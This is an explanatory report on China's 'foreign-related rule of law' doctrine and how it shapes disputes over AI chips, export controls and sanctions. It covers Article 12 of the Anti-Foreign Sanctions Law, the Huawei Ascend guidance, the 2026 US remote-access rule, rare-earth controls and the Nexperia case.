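# China's "foreign-related rule of law" doctrine and its use in AI governance

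## What the doctrine says and where it came from

Foreign-related rule of law (涉外法治, *shewai fazhi*) is the Chinese Communist Party's doctrine on using law to serve China's interests in matters that involve other countries. Some English sources shorten it to FRROL. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, named it in 2019. It covers a wide range of subjects, including statutes against foreign sanctions, commercial courts, the training of lawyers and the drafting of treaties. AI is a small but contested part of the doctrine's subject matter. The United States restricts the chips that Chinese developers can buy, China restricts minerals and technology that foreign industries need, and both governments want influence over international AI rules. Chinese officials and scholars who write about AI often pursue the doctrine's aims without using its name.

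In legal Chinese, 涉外 ("foreign-related") is an ordinary word for anything with a foreign element, such as a contract with an overseas buyer. Matthew Erie, a scholar of Chinese law at Oxford, reports in *Foreign Policy Implications for China's "Foreign-Related 'Rule of Law'"* that many Western policymakers take the English translation to mean that China wants to impose its legal system on other states. He found no such aim in the policy documents and doubts that China has the capacity to do this.

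### Law under party leadership

Xi rejects the usual meaning of "rule of law" in liberal democracies, which is that law binds the rulers and independent courts can hold them to it. In an August 2018 speech to a new party commission, *Strengthen the Party's Leadership in the Comprehensive Rule of Law* (Xi 2018), he ruled out Western "constitutionalism", the separation of powers and judicial independence. He described legislation as the procedure that turns the party's positions into the will of the state.

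Xi still meant the law to bind officials, and in the same speech he complained at length about those who ignore it. Gansu province, for instance, revised its rules for the Qilian Mountain nature reserve three times, still left them at odds with national regulations, and let the reserve suffer serious damage. Law in this system disciplines provincial governments, police forces and companies, but no outside body can use it against the party leadership.

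*China's Foreign-related Rule of Law* (Pieke, Sprick and Ahl, 2026), a study for the Dutch-funded China Knowledge Network, uses a distinction from legal theory to describe the change under Xi. A "thin" rule of law requires only clear and impartial procedures, while a "thick" one also ties the law to substantive values, which Western scholars normally take to be liberal and democratic. Pieke and colleagues argue that Xi has built his own thick version, with party leadership as the value, but they are much less sure that it has changed legal practice.

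### How the phrase rose through party documents

The doctrine's aims predate its name. In October 2014 the party's Central Committee called for stronger "foreign-related legal work", a bigger Chinese voice in international legal affairs and the use of legal means to protect sovereignty, security and development interests. The term 涉外法治 ("foreign-related rule of law") appears in that decision, within a phrase about training personnel. *论新时代涉外法治工作格局* (Zhang Wenxian, 2025), an article on how this work fits together, quotes the passage.

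Xi first used the phrase as the name of a separate policy on 25 February 2019. The Chinese report of that meeting by Xinhua, the state news agency, *习近平主持召开中央全面依法治国委员会第二次会议* (2019), records Xi's call for the "building of foreign-related rule of law". Xinhua's English report, *Xi highlights favorable legal environment for reform, development, stability* (2019), omits the phrase and mentions only the training of lawyers and services for "foreign-related legal affairs", so a foreign reader could easily have missed its first use. Both reports emphasize the business climate, but a fuller *People's Daily* account, quoted by Zhang, also includes a demand for faster work on extraterritorial application, which means applying Chinese law to conduct outside China.

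The party then promoted the phrase quickly. In October 2019, a plenum (a full meeting of the Central Committee) wrote it into the plan for modernising the state. The next plenum, in October 2020, introduced the term "foreign-related rule of law *system*" in a passage about multilateralism and the United Nations. A month later, at a central conference on law-based governance, Xi called for domestic and foreign-related rule of law to advance together. Huo Zhengxin, in *The Fundamental Purpose and Implementation Path of Advancing the Rule of Law*, counts that formula among the core tenets of "Xi Jinping Thought on the Rule of Law". Erie dates the initiative from this conference, which is why some accounts begin in 2020.

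The Politburo, the party's top leadership body of about two dozen people, held a study session on the subject in November 2023. In July 2024 another plenum demanded a single mechanism to link legislation, enforcement, courts, compliance, legal services and training. Huo points out that the plenum dealt with the doctrine in two places, once as a matter of law and once as a matter of national security.

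The planning documents for 2026–2030 show the same split. Chapter 58 of the *15th Five-Year Plan* has one sentence on the doctrine, which promises to "work faster to improve the system and capacity" for it. In the next sentence, the plan promises better mediation, arbitration and litigation for international commercial disputes, and backs the International Organization for Mediation, an intergovernmental body that China initiated. The security chapter of the party's October 2025 recommendations, on which the government based the plan, is blunter. It calls for a stronger fight against foreign sanctions, interference and "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese government's critical term for US law applied to people and firms abroad.

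### Zhang's definition and the "four uses"

Zhang, a senior professor at Jilin University, offers the fullest definition of the doctrine. It begins with sovereign activity, in which state bodies, under the party's unified leadership, use legal rules and methods to handle foreign-related affairs, "carry out external struggle", cooperate with other countries and take part in global governance. It also covers private activity, in which citizens and companies use law, custom and precedent to avoid risks and settle disputes. Zhang treats "law" broadly, counting the foreign policies of the party and state among the standards that the doctrine applies.

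Chinese scholars disagree about the scope of "foreign-related rule of law". Mo Jihong, in *论涉外法治的底层逻辑*, classes it as domestic law, distinct from international law, and holds that treaties may not violate the constitution. Huo gives it both a domestic and an international dimension. Erie read the Chinese literature, talked to leading scholars, and concluded that there was no real consensus. *China's foreign-related 'Rule of Law'* (2025, *Hague Journal on the Rule of Law*) also treats the concept as fluid.

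Zhang's more practical contribution is a scheme of "four uses" of law, each with court cases attached.

**Chinese law applied abroad.** Under Article 8 of the Criminal Law, Chinese courts can try foreigners for serious crimes committed abroad against China or its citizens. On that basis, a court sentenced to death four leaders of the gang behind an attack on the Mekong river. Zhang's commercial example is Huawei's suit against InterDigital, an American patent licensor. Chinese judges found under China's antimonopoly law that InterDigital had set excessive prices and unreasonably tied licences together.

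**Foreign law applied in China.** China applies foreign law selectively. In 2024 the Supreme People's Court published its first model cases on finding and applying foreign law, including disputes decided under Delaware company law and Tajikistan's civil code. Zhang also includes here the party's promise to align Chinese rules on subsidies, labour, e-commerce and other matters with high-standard trade agreements.

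Zhang wants more Chinese lawyers who can use foreign law in China's defence, as in Xiaomi's case against the US Defense Department, and quotes an old saying about treating people in their own way. In January 2021 the department listed the phone maker as a Chinese military company, which barred Americans from holding its shares. Xiaomi and three shareholders sued in the federal court in Washington. They argued that the department had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, exceeded its powers under the 1999 defence authorisation act, and taken property and liberty without due process. The court suspended the listing, the department settled, and Xiaomi came off the list.

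On international law, Zhang cites China's record at the World Trade Organization, where it started in 2001 as an inexperienced defendant and by 2022 had won a case against American anti-subsidy duties.

The Xiaomi case is the most revealing of these. The company won because an independent judge overruled a defence ministry on a question of national security, and Xi had told the party to avoid courts with that kind of independence. A foreign firm hit by a Chinese countermeasure (a restriction imposed in answer to a foreign measure that China regards as unlawful or discriminatory) cannot bring an equivalent suit. Pieke and colleagues note that under the Foreign Relations Law of 2023, decisions on countermeasures are final and Chinese courts cannot review them.

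### The Foreign Relations Law and the bodies in charge

The 2023 Foreign Relations Law is the closest the doctrine has to a basic statute. Article 33 gives China the right to take countermeasures against acts that breach international law and endanger its sovereignty, security or development interests. Article 37 requires the state to protect Chinese citizens, organisations and interests overseas. Much of the rest sets out plans for future legislation and creates no penalties or grounds for a legal claim.

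The Foreign Relations Law's rule on treaties is more consequential: carrying out a treaty must not harm China's sovereignty, national security or public interests. The legislature's Constitution Office, in *关于对外关系法草案合宪性涉宪性问题的研究意见* (2024), found nothing unconstitutional in the draft law and noted that this was the first time a statute had defined the relation between treaties and the constitution. Pieke and colleagues think the rule comes close to a blanket exemption from any treaty and call it highly problematic under the Vienna Convention, the international agreement on how treaties bind states. A treaty partner probably could not rule out China using it that way.

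Around this law, Pieke and colleagues count more than 50 laws and regulations devoted to foreign-related issues, and over 150 others with some provision on them. The number has grown because China now has people, investments and organisations all over the world, and protecting them has become a priority for its diplomacy. Huang Huikang, a former diplomat and member of the UN's International Law Commission whom Pieke and colleagues describe as the doctrine's intellectual architect, writes that "an 'overseas China' (without territorial attributes) is taking shape". In *Accurately Comprehending the Concept of "Rule of Law in Foreign-Related Affairs"* (2023), Huang calls the doctrine a critical innovation in socialist rule of law. Huang nonetheless places it within domestic law, and treats international law as an increasingly important tool in "external struggles" and a field in which China needs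 more discourse power (话语权), the ability to set the agenda and wording of international rules.

Xi chairs the party commission responsible for foreign-related rule of law, but it meets only a few times a year and its office sits inside the Ministry of Justice. Its secretariat consists entirely of people from the legislatures and from justice and security organs. Pieke and colleagues find that the better-resourced party bodies for policing, discipline and national security dominate the work, and that the foreign-policy establishment has only weak links to it. The security bodies' influence helps to explain actions that make sense for policing but embarrass diplomats, such as the unofficial "police stations" in Chinese communities abroad.

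This account needs correcting for AI, which Pieke and colleagues partly do. The Ministry of Commerce is the main body that applies export controls, lists of sanctioned companies and the Blocking Rules, which let it forbid compliance with certain foreign laws. Its role in designing the rules is unclear, but a chip company is likely to deal with it.

### Opening up or "external struggle"

The official account of the Politburo session of 27 November 2023 is the best single text for judging whether the doctrine is meant to make China safer for foreign business or to prepare it for legal conflict. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington has published it in Chinese and English. Speaking after a lecture by Huang Huikang, Xi said in a single sentence that work on the foreign-related rule of law was urgent both for "high-level opening up" and for dealing with external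 risks and challenges.

*China's "foreign-related legal system" now emphasizes facilitating "favorable external environment"*, published in the newsletter Pekingnology, interprets the 2023 session as a turn towards openness. The longest paragraph in the account of the session is about intellectual property, the rights of foreign-invested companies and adopting demanding international trade rules. Xi's earlier language was more confrontational. In 2018 he told officials to "take up legal weapons" in external struggles, and in 2021 he wanted better laws against sanctions, interference and long-arm jurisdiction. None of those terms appears in the 2023 account.

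The contrast Pekingnology draws is partly right, but it is less clear than the newsletter suggests. The 2018 passage does not use the doctrine's name. In the 2020 speech, which Pekingnology also places on the harder side, Xi told Chinese companies to respect local law abroad. In 2023 he still called for a "security chain" of law to protect overseas interests.

Later events have not confirmed a turn away from "struggle". In January 2026, Huo called for a body of law that could serve both offence and defence. In April 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations on supply-chain security and on foreign states' improper extraterritorial jurisdiction. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Five-Year Plan for Managed Confrontation* interprets the current five-year plan as a framework for sustained confrontation, with export-control and anti-sanctions law among its tools, though it analyses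 the plan as a whole. Still, the doctrine is hard to interpret purely as "struggle", since Delaware company law is not needed to fight the United States.

*涉外法治的国家范式与全球范式* (He Zhipeng, 2024) gives a more convincing account from inside the Chinese debate. It describes a national paradigm, concerned with China's own interests, and a global one, concerned with a better international order. The two sometimes help and sometimes obstruct each other, and the national one has to come first. On this view, opening up is a real aim, but it gives way when it conflicts with security.

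### The lawfare charge and the Chinese reply

In *Summitry and Lawfare*, Katherine Wilhelm (2026), who directs the U.S.-Asia Law Institute at New York University, objects to the doctrine's name. Wilhelm writes that the policy has little to do with law constraining power and is "clearly an exercise in lawfare", the use of law as a field of combat. Xi never needed a statute to stop mineral exports, but in Wilhelm's view statutes add coordination between agencies, predictability, and threats that other governments believe.

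Chinese defenders of the doctrine argue first that it responds to foreign pressure. Guo Li's *以大协同格局加强涉外法治建设* presents it as a response to financial and technology sanctions that Guo calls hegemonic and bullying. In 2023 the Foreign Ministry published a long report accusing the United States of abusing long-arm jurisdiction. Chinese officials also say that their laws support the international order. Li Yongsheng, the Foreign Ministry's acting commissioner in Hong Kong, told a legal forum that China upholds an order based on international law and that statutes such as the Foreign Relations Law improve the fit between domestic and international rules, according to the Hong Kong Department of Justice's *融通与发展法治论坛顺利举行* (2023).

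Wilhelm concedes much of the first point. China borrows directly from American practice, including blacklists of companies and politicians, which makes it awkward for Washington to call the results illegal. But copying the United States doesn't make a measure lawful. Pieke and colleagues report a similar objection from legal scholars, who say that the Foreign Ministry misdescribed American jurisdiction and that imitation exposes China to the same accusation. Erie found that some Chinese academics and commercial lawyers worried that heavy state involvement would politicise ordinary business deals.

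The reply is a strong answer to a charge of hypocrisy from Washington but does little to answer Wilhelm's main point, because American overreach has no bearing on whether Chinese law restrains Chinese power. The *Hague Journal* article offers the hope that the doctrine might become a way to hold China to account. Article 33 gives critics a standard to cite, since it ties countermeasures to a breach of international law, but they will have to cite it outside Chinese courts. Pieke and colleagues think governments that see the doctrine only as lawfare will underestimate how much ordinary legal business it also organises.

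### The American chip controls

The American measures that matter most for AI date from 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. It tightened the limits in October 2023, after Nvidia had designed versions for Chinese customers that stayed just below them. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the chips, so the United States also controls goods made abroad, through the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies to certain goods if they are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant that relies on equipment made with it, and if they are going to a destination or buyer that the rule covers. Since almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools, a Taiwanese manufacturer may need US permission to fill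 a Chinese order. The department used a version of the rule against Huawei in 2020 and added versions for AI chips and supercomputers in 2022. American officials justify the controls by the military uses of advanced computing, while the Chinese government regards them as long-arm jurisdiction. Washington has loosened them at times, as in December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China.

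## The Huawei Ascend dispute and the laws against obeying US chip rules

US chip controls limit what China can buy. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department also targeted China's own chips, warning companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips, which compete with Nvidia's, could break US export law. On 21 May China's Commerce Ministry replied that carrying out the US guidance could break Chinese law. A company with business in both countries therefore risked breaking US law if it used the chips and Chinese law if it stopped using them to comply with the guidance.

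### What each government said

The department published its guidance on 13 May. It first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, but soon dropped that claim and warned only of a risk. Under the foreign direct product rule, making or shipping the chips without a US licence may have been illegal, even though a Chinese company designed them. If so, General Prohibition 10 of the US export regulations forbids anyone who knows of the violation to buy, use, finance or service the chips.

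The Chinese ministry also hedged its statement. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War*, the ministry's spokesperson said that the US measures "may constitute discriminatory restrictions against Chinese companies" and that anyone who implemented them, or helped to do so, might be violating the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Wang and Ma (2025), in *China vows to counter US curbs on AI chips*, a report for the state-run China Daily, keep the hedge in their translation, which says that anyone who "enforces or assists in enforcing" the measures "will risk violating" Chinese law. Geopolitechs goes slightly further than the ministry did, concluding that the Chinese government considers the guidance a discriminatory measure under the law.

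The phrase "foreign-related rule of law" does not appear in either outlet's quotations from the statement, but Pieke and colleagues apply it to China's anti-sanctions laws, which they describe as part of a "legal sword and shield" against American use of law.

### How Article 12 works

The ministry was relying on Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. The article bars any organisation or individual, Chinese or foreign, from implementing or helping to implement a foreign state's discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens or organisations. China can enforce the ban in two ways.

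- **Administrative orders.** The State Council issued implementing rules, Order 803, in March 2025, two months before the Ascend dispute. Article 17 lets government departments summon an offender for an interview, order it to correct its conduct and take other appropriate action.
- **Private lawsuits.** Article 12 lets Chinese citizens and organisations sue in a Chinese court if the violation has harmed their lawful rights and interests. They can ask the court to stop the conduct and award damages. Article 18 of Order 803 confirms this. Huawei could therefore sue a customer itself, without waiting for the ministry.

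Yang Jie, a Shanghai lawyer whom Wang and Ma interviewed, thought this put Huawei in a better position than when the first Trump administration sanctioned it, because China had no such law then.

### A company that drops Ascend chips

Suppose a European carmaker trains its driver-assistance software on Ascend servers in Shanghai and also sells cars in the United States. Its lawyers, having read the American guidance, advise it to stop using the servers. If it continues, it risks US penalties for knowingly using the chips. If it stops, it is arguably carrying out the American measure in China, and Huawei can seek compensation for the lost business.

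Article 12 does not apply if the carmaker stops because the project has ended or because other chips suit it better. The case therefore depends on motive, which an outsider will struggle to prove, since a careful company will presumably keep its real reason out of its emails. Geopolitechs points out that neither the law nor Order 803 defines "implementing" or "assisting in implementing". Its examples are a company that requires compliance with the US guidance in its supply contracts and one that only commissions a risk assessment because of the guidance. It is unclear whether either would count as assisting.

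The carmaker also has nobody to ask for permission. The European Union's blocking statute forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions, but a company can apply for a waiver if disobeying would seriously damage it. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law has no waiver. China's Blocking Rules, which the Commerce Ministry issued in January 2021, do let a company apply for an exemption, but only from a specific order under the rules, and the ministry issued no such order about the Ascend guidance in the year after it came out. The rules are also aimed at foreign laws that interfere with Chinese dealings with third countries, so they fit a Malaysian buyer of Ascend chips better than a user in Shanghai.

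If the carmaker kept the chips, it could try pleading Chinese law in an American court, because US judges sometimes excuse a defendant whose own government compelled the conduct. The best-known Chinese attempt came from vitamin C producers whom American buyers had accused of fixing prices. The producers said Chinese rules required them to do so, and China's Commerce Ministry told the court the same. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that judges need not treat a foreign government's account of its own law as conclusive, but the producers won on appeal in 2021. Geopolitechs wrongly says the case settled before it reached the Supreme Court.

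A chip case would be harder, because the US government would plead national security and judges usually defer to it on that. US courts also tend to disregard foreign blocking laws that are too broad, or so rarely enforced that the risk of punishment is "slight and speculative", according to Li Qingming's (2019) study of American jurisdiction abroad, *论美国域外管辖*. Article 12 was open to both objections in 2025. Its vagueness lets Chinese officials decide whom to punish, but also weakens the defence of anyone who complies.

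### The shipyard that got paid

Geopolitechs knew of only one public case under Article 12 when the Ascend dispute began. A Chinese company had built a floating oil-storage and water-treatment module for a European customer. After the company finished the work, the US Treasury added it to the sanctions list for violating sanctions on Russia, and the customer refused to pay nearly 100 million yuan. The company sued in China, invoking the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and the Blocking Rules. The customer then obtained a licence from the US Treasury and paid.

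Geopolitechs traces the case to the Supreme People's Court's 2024 work report but does not name the court that heard it. If it was the only public case, it is presumably the Article 12 case associated with the Nanjing Maritime Court.

We can't infer much about Ascend from the builder's good result. The builder had finished the work and was owed a fixed sum, and its customer could satisfy both governments because the Treasury was willing to license the payment. Huawei would be claiming for orders that a customer decided not to place. That customer could ask the Commerce Department for permission to use the chips, but the department had just warned the world about them.

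### What Chinese scholars expected of blocking laws

Chinese legal scholars had considered most of these problems before China had either the Blocking Rules or the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Li, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Liao Shiping (2019), in *国内法域外适用及其应对*, both published in mid-2019, a few months after Xi named the doctrine. Neither uses its name. Both regard American overreach as a real problem but are lukewarm about blocking laws as the answer.

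The most encouraging precedent in Li's history dates from 1982, when the Reagan administration was trying to obstruct a Soviet gas pipeline. In June it barred foreign companies from supplying goods made with American technical data, a restriction much like the foreign direct product rule. Britain used a 1980 statute to forbid four companies from complying, and the European Community and Japan also protested. In November, after talks, Washington lifted the restrictions on European companies. But these were American allies acting together, and it is hard to know how much the British statute contributed.

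Li also noted that states seldom enforce their blocking laws. France had a single case before 2009, in which a lawyer paid a fine of 10,000 euros. Blocking laws work especially badly against export controls, because foreign manufacturers depend on American technology and licences and want to keep selling to Americans, so many comply voluntarily. Li thought the United States would ignore a Chinese blocking law that was weakly enforced. It might also ignore a strictly enforced one, and Chinese companies would then face punishment from both sides. Li wanted China to improve its blocking legislation but thought the contents needed more study. In the meantime, Li recommended that the government work with other countries that objected to American jurisdiction and that Chinese companies fight their cases in American courts.

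Liao, of Beijing Normal University, doubted that any blocking law could do much while the dollar and the American economy were so dominant, and noted that the EU had never really put its own into effect. Liao also saw little hope in the World Trade Organization for a company like Fujian Jinhua, a chipmaker Washington cut off from American technology in 2018, because WTO rules leave room for national security measures. Liao thought China would do better to apply more of its own law abroad, because a state with powers comparable to those of the US can bargain with Washington in a way that a single company cannot.

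As an example of how to begin, Liao cites a mundane case from 2018, in which a market regulator at a Shanghai airport fined Booking.com, a Dutch company, 200,000 yuan for advertising hotels as five-star when they had no such rating. The statute did not say whether it covered businesses outside China. The regulator decided that it did, and Booking.com did not object.

This proposal is hard to reconcile with official complaints about long-arm jurisdiction. Liao cites the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may apply its law to conduct abroad unless international law forbids it, but may not enforce that law in another state's territory. On that reading, many American measures are lawful, and China may adopt similar ones. Liao accepts this and criticizes only the abuse of long-arm jurisdiction.

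The case for Article 12, then, has to rest on its value as a threat. It might make a company hesitate before dropping a Chinese supplier, even if no court ever hears a case under it. Geopolitechs objects that the article's undefined terms make it "highly policy-driven", which seems right as a description of the law in 2025. Officials can choose to pursue only the companies that China doesn't need. This discretion is useful in bargaining with Washington, but a company trying to obey the law cannot find out in advance what it requires.

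### Decree 835 and the first blocking order

Decree 835, the State Council's April 2026 regulations on improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, widens the Blocking Rules and adds a "malicious entity list". The list lets the government single out particular organisations, rather than prohibit a kind of conduct as Article 12 does. Decree 835 also outranks the Blocking Rules and, as a State Council regulation, binds other ministries. The Blocking Rules are a ministry's rules, which under Chinese law can carry little more than warnings and limited fines.

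The Chinese government issued its first blocking order on 2 May 2026, more than five years after the Blocking Rules came out. The order concerned US sanctions on five refineries, but it was also an indirect warning to chip companies, because it showed that the government would now use a power it had long left idle. It may also help Chinese defendants slightly in American courts, where judges consider whether a blocking law is enforced, though a single order is limited evidence of enforcement.

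### The measures of August 2026

China's next large set of countermeasures also had little to do with chips. According to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026), the Commerce Ministry announced them on 5 August in response to restrictions by the US Federal Communications Commission. Since the US and Chinese presidents met in Busan in 2025, the commission had acted against Chinese telecoms operators, testing laboratories, drones, routers and submarine cables, and had recently added robotics equipment and power inverters.

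| Chinese measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Ban on transactions and cooperation with anyone in China | Six US entities |
| Case-by-case review of exports | Drones, key parts and related technology going to the United States |
| National security review | Imported printers and copiers |
| Suspension of follow-up factory inspections | US agencies that inspect on behalf of Chinese certification bodies |

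The ministry put the six entities on its countermeasure list because they had "assisted and supported" US sanctions related to Xinjiang. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law provides for both a countermeasure list and a ban on transactions and cooperation with people in China, so it was very probably the legal basis. The drone controls fall under export-control law, and the inspections fall under product certification.

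By August 2026 China had punished American organisations for helping with US sanctions. Punishing a European or Chinese company for quietly changing its chip supplier would go considerably further. The ministry called the package "overall restrained".

### The US rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them by the hour in Malaysia or Thailand (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). On 16 November, the US Commerce Department released a rule meant to end this. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

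The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre, "wherever located", if the supplier knows the centre will give a Chinese company access to a significant volume of computing power. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The restriction also covers Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US measure of computing power. That is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

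The rule also covers data centres that already have their chips. If a centre starts selling significant computing power to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence. Those already selling it have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau will judge applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, because it did not think they posed the same threat.

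Separately, sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to China. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The bureau also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. It justified these measures by warning that rented computing power could be used to train models for weapons development and cyber-espionage, and called the new control "a logical extension" of the existing ones.

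The new rule is a clearer case for Article 12 than the Ascend guidance was, because it sorts customers by where their headquarters are, whereas the guidance concerned a product. A Malaysian data centre that cuts off a Chinese client to protect its supply of Nvidia chips would fairly literally be carrying out a foreign restriction on a Chinese organisation. Before cutting anyone off, it has to look into who owns its customers, which again raises the question of whether due diligence counts as assisting. The client could sue in China, though a judgment would be worth little unless the data centre had assets or business there.

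The Chinese government did not make this argument. On 17 November the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and departing from what the two presidents had agreed. The ministry said China would take countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua reported that the Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Li points out that in American law "long-arm jurisdiction" means only a court's power over certain out-of-state defendants in civil suits, so the two governments use the term differently. In these reports, neither ministry cited Decree 835 or the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which the Commerce Ministry had named in the Ascend dispute.

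The most likely reason is diplomatic. Trump and Xi were conspicuously friendly when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, though the dispute over AI chips stayed open (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that Chinese officials blamed the new curbs on divisions inside the American administration, which gave them a reason to protect the relationship with Trump himself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives that view some support because it attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

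As of 20 November, China had threatened countermeasures but not imposed them. It also had stronger leverage than Article 12, because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

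## Controls on minerals, chips and AI technology leaving China

China chose not to retaliate against the remote-access rule by restricting metal exports. On 24 November 2026, eight days after Washington released the rule, the Commerce Ministry extended its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension runs until 27 January 2027. A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called the extension "continued goodwill and flexibility". The ban comes from a December 2024 notice that also bars exports of dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. The ministry left that second restriction in force.

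The 2024 notice also applies outside China. Under the text reprinted by Guangxi News, anyone in any country who passes the banned Chinese-origin items to an American buyer is legally liable. The notice cites the Export Control Law and does not mention "foreign-related rule of law". Like Wilhelm, Pieke and colleagues apply that phrase to China's export controls.

### Licences, bans and a catch-all clause

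The Export Control Law of 2020 covers goods, technology and services, and it defines export control to include re-export and transit. In an April 2026 study for the China Knowledge Network, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues think the system exists mainly for deterrence and coercion in economic conflict, with some secondary benefit to Chinese industry.

The Commerce Ministry can put an item on a control list, so that every export needs a licence, or control an unlisted item for up to two years. It can also ban exports of dual-use items to a particular buyer. Pieke and colleagues trace these bans from the US military in 2024 to American companies and a conservative think tank in 2025. The ministry extended the bans to eight Taiwanese companies in July 2025 and to the Japanese military in February 2026.

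Licensing gives officials the most discretion. Rao (2025), in *China's Turn to National Security Lawfare*, points out that they can adjust how much of a mineral leaves the country and where it goes. After China imposed its rare-earth controls, exports to some countries collapsed and then recovered, while other countries waited longer for a recovery. The State Council's 2024 regulations on dual-use items set out the licensing procedure and let the Ministry of Commerce extend it to certain goods made abroad.

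The Foreign Trade Law provides a second legal basis. Its grounds for restricting trade used to closely follow the general exceptions in the WTO's goods agreement. An amendment in force since 1 March 2026 also allows restrictions "under other circumstances, if necessary". Pieke and colleagues note that open clauses like this are common in Chinese law. It would now be very hard to argue that an export restriction lacked a basis in Chinese law, but the amendment does not change China's WTO obligations.

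### The rare-earth controls of October 2025

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which are used in powerful magnets. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven of them. On 9 October the Ministry of Commerce greatly expanded the controls. 中金在线's *涉超硬材料、稀土、锂电池等出口管制 商务部、海关总署连发4则公告* (2025) reprints four conventional announcements, which required licences to export five more rare earths, rare-earth processing equipment, superhard materials, and some battery and graphite products.

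Announcement No. 61, issued the same day, applied to goods made abroad. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to sell listed goods to another foreign country if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. For example, a Japanese company would need a licence to sell a South Korean customer a $1,000 magnet containing $1 worth of Chinese dysprosium. The same requirement would apply to listed goods made with Chinese technology for mining, smelting or magnet-making.

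The ministry said it would in principle refuse applications involving foreign militaries. It would review applications case by case when the buyer was developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the equipment and materials to produce them. The same review applied to research on AI "with potential military uses". That phrase could describe much AI research, so the ministry would have had wide discretion over suppliers to the chip and AI industries.

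China's rule on goods made with Chinese technology replicates the American foreign direct product rule. The 0.1% test is modelled on the American *de minimis* rule, although Rao traces it to the foreign direct product rule too. The *de minimis* rule covers foreign goods containing more than a set share of controlled American content. That share is usually 25%, or 10% for embargoed destinations, so the Chinese version was far stricter. It would also have been hard to enforce. Pieke and colleagues note that China does not inspect end users abroad, although the Export Control Law allows it.

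The rules for foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December 2025 but did not. Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods, then met Xi in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended its "50% rule", which had extended export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted companies. On 9 November 2026 the ministry extended China's suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

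| Chinese control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| October 2025 controls, including those on foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to 16 US entities (April 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to the US (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
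| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users (December 2024) | In force |

Although the ban is suspended, the ministry's spokesperson said on 9 November that companies wanting to supply the 16 American entities must still apply for a licence.

Decree 834, the State Council's 2026 regulations on supply-chain security, could make the October rules harder to obey if they return. It lets the government investigate and restrict foreigners who harm Chinese companies by departing from "the normal principles of market transactions". Pieke and colleagues warn that even research on supply chains in China could now be illegal. On that worst-case reading, the Japanese magnet maker might break Decree 834 by tracing its Chinese content to a tenth of a percent, as the October rules would require.

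### Nexperia

The Nexperia dispute concerned ordinary chips, not AI chips. Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes cheap components such as diodes and transistors, which carmakers use in huge numbers. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company that the United States blacklisted in December 2024.

On 30 September 2025, one day after the United States announced the 50% rule, the Dutch economy minister used an emergency law to stop Nexperia from moving assets or changing its management without approval, because he feared that production and know-how would leave Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive at the request of other managers. On 4 October, China's Commerce Ministry prohibited Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary and its subcontractors from exporting finished components.

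The ban hurt because Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of its European output to China for packaging. Car factories began to run short of chips within weeks. After Trump and Xi met, China exempted chips for civilian use, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order. The court's measures stayed in place, so Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia.

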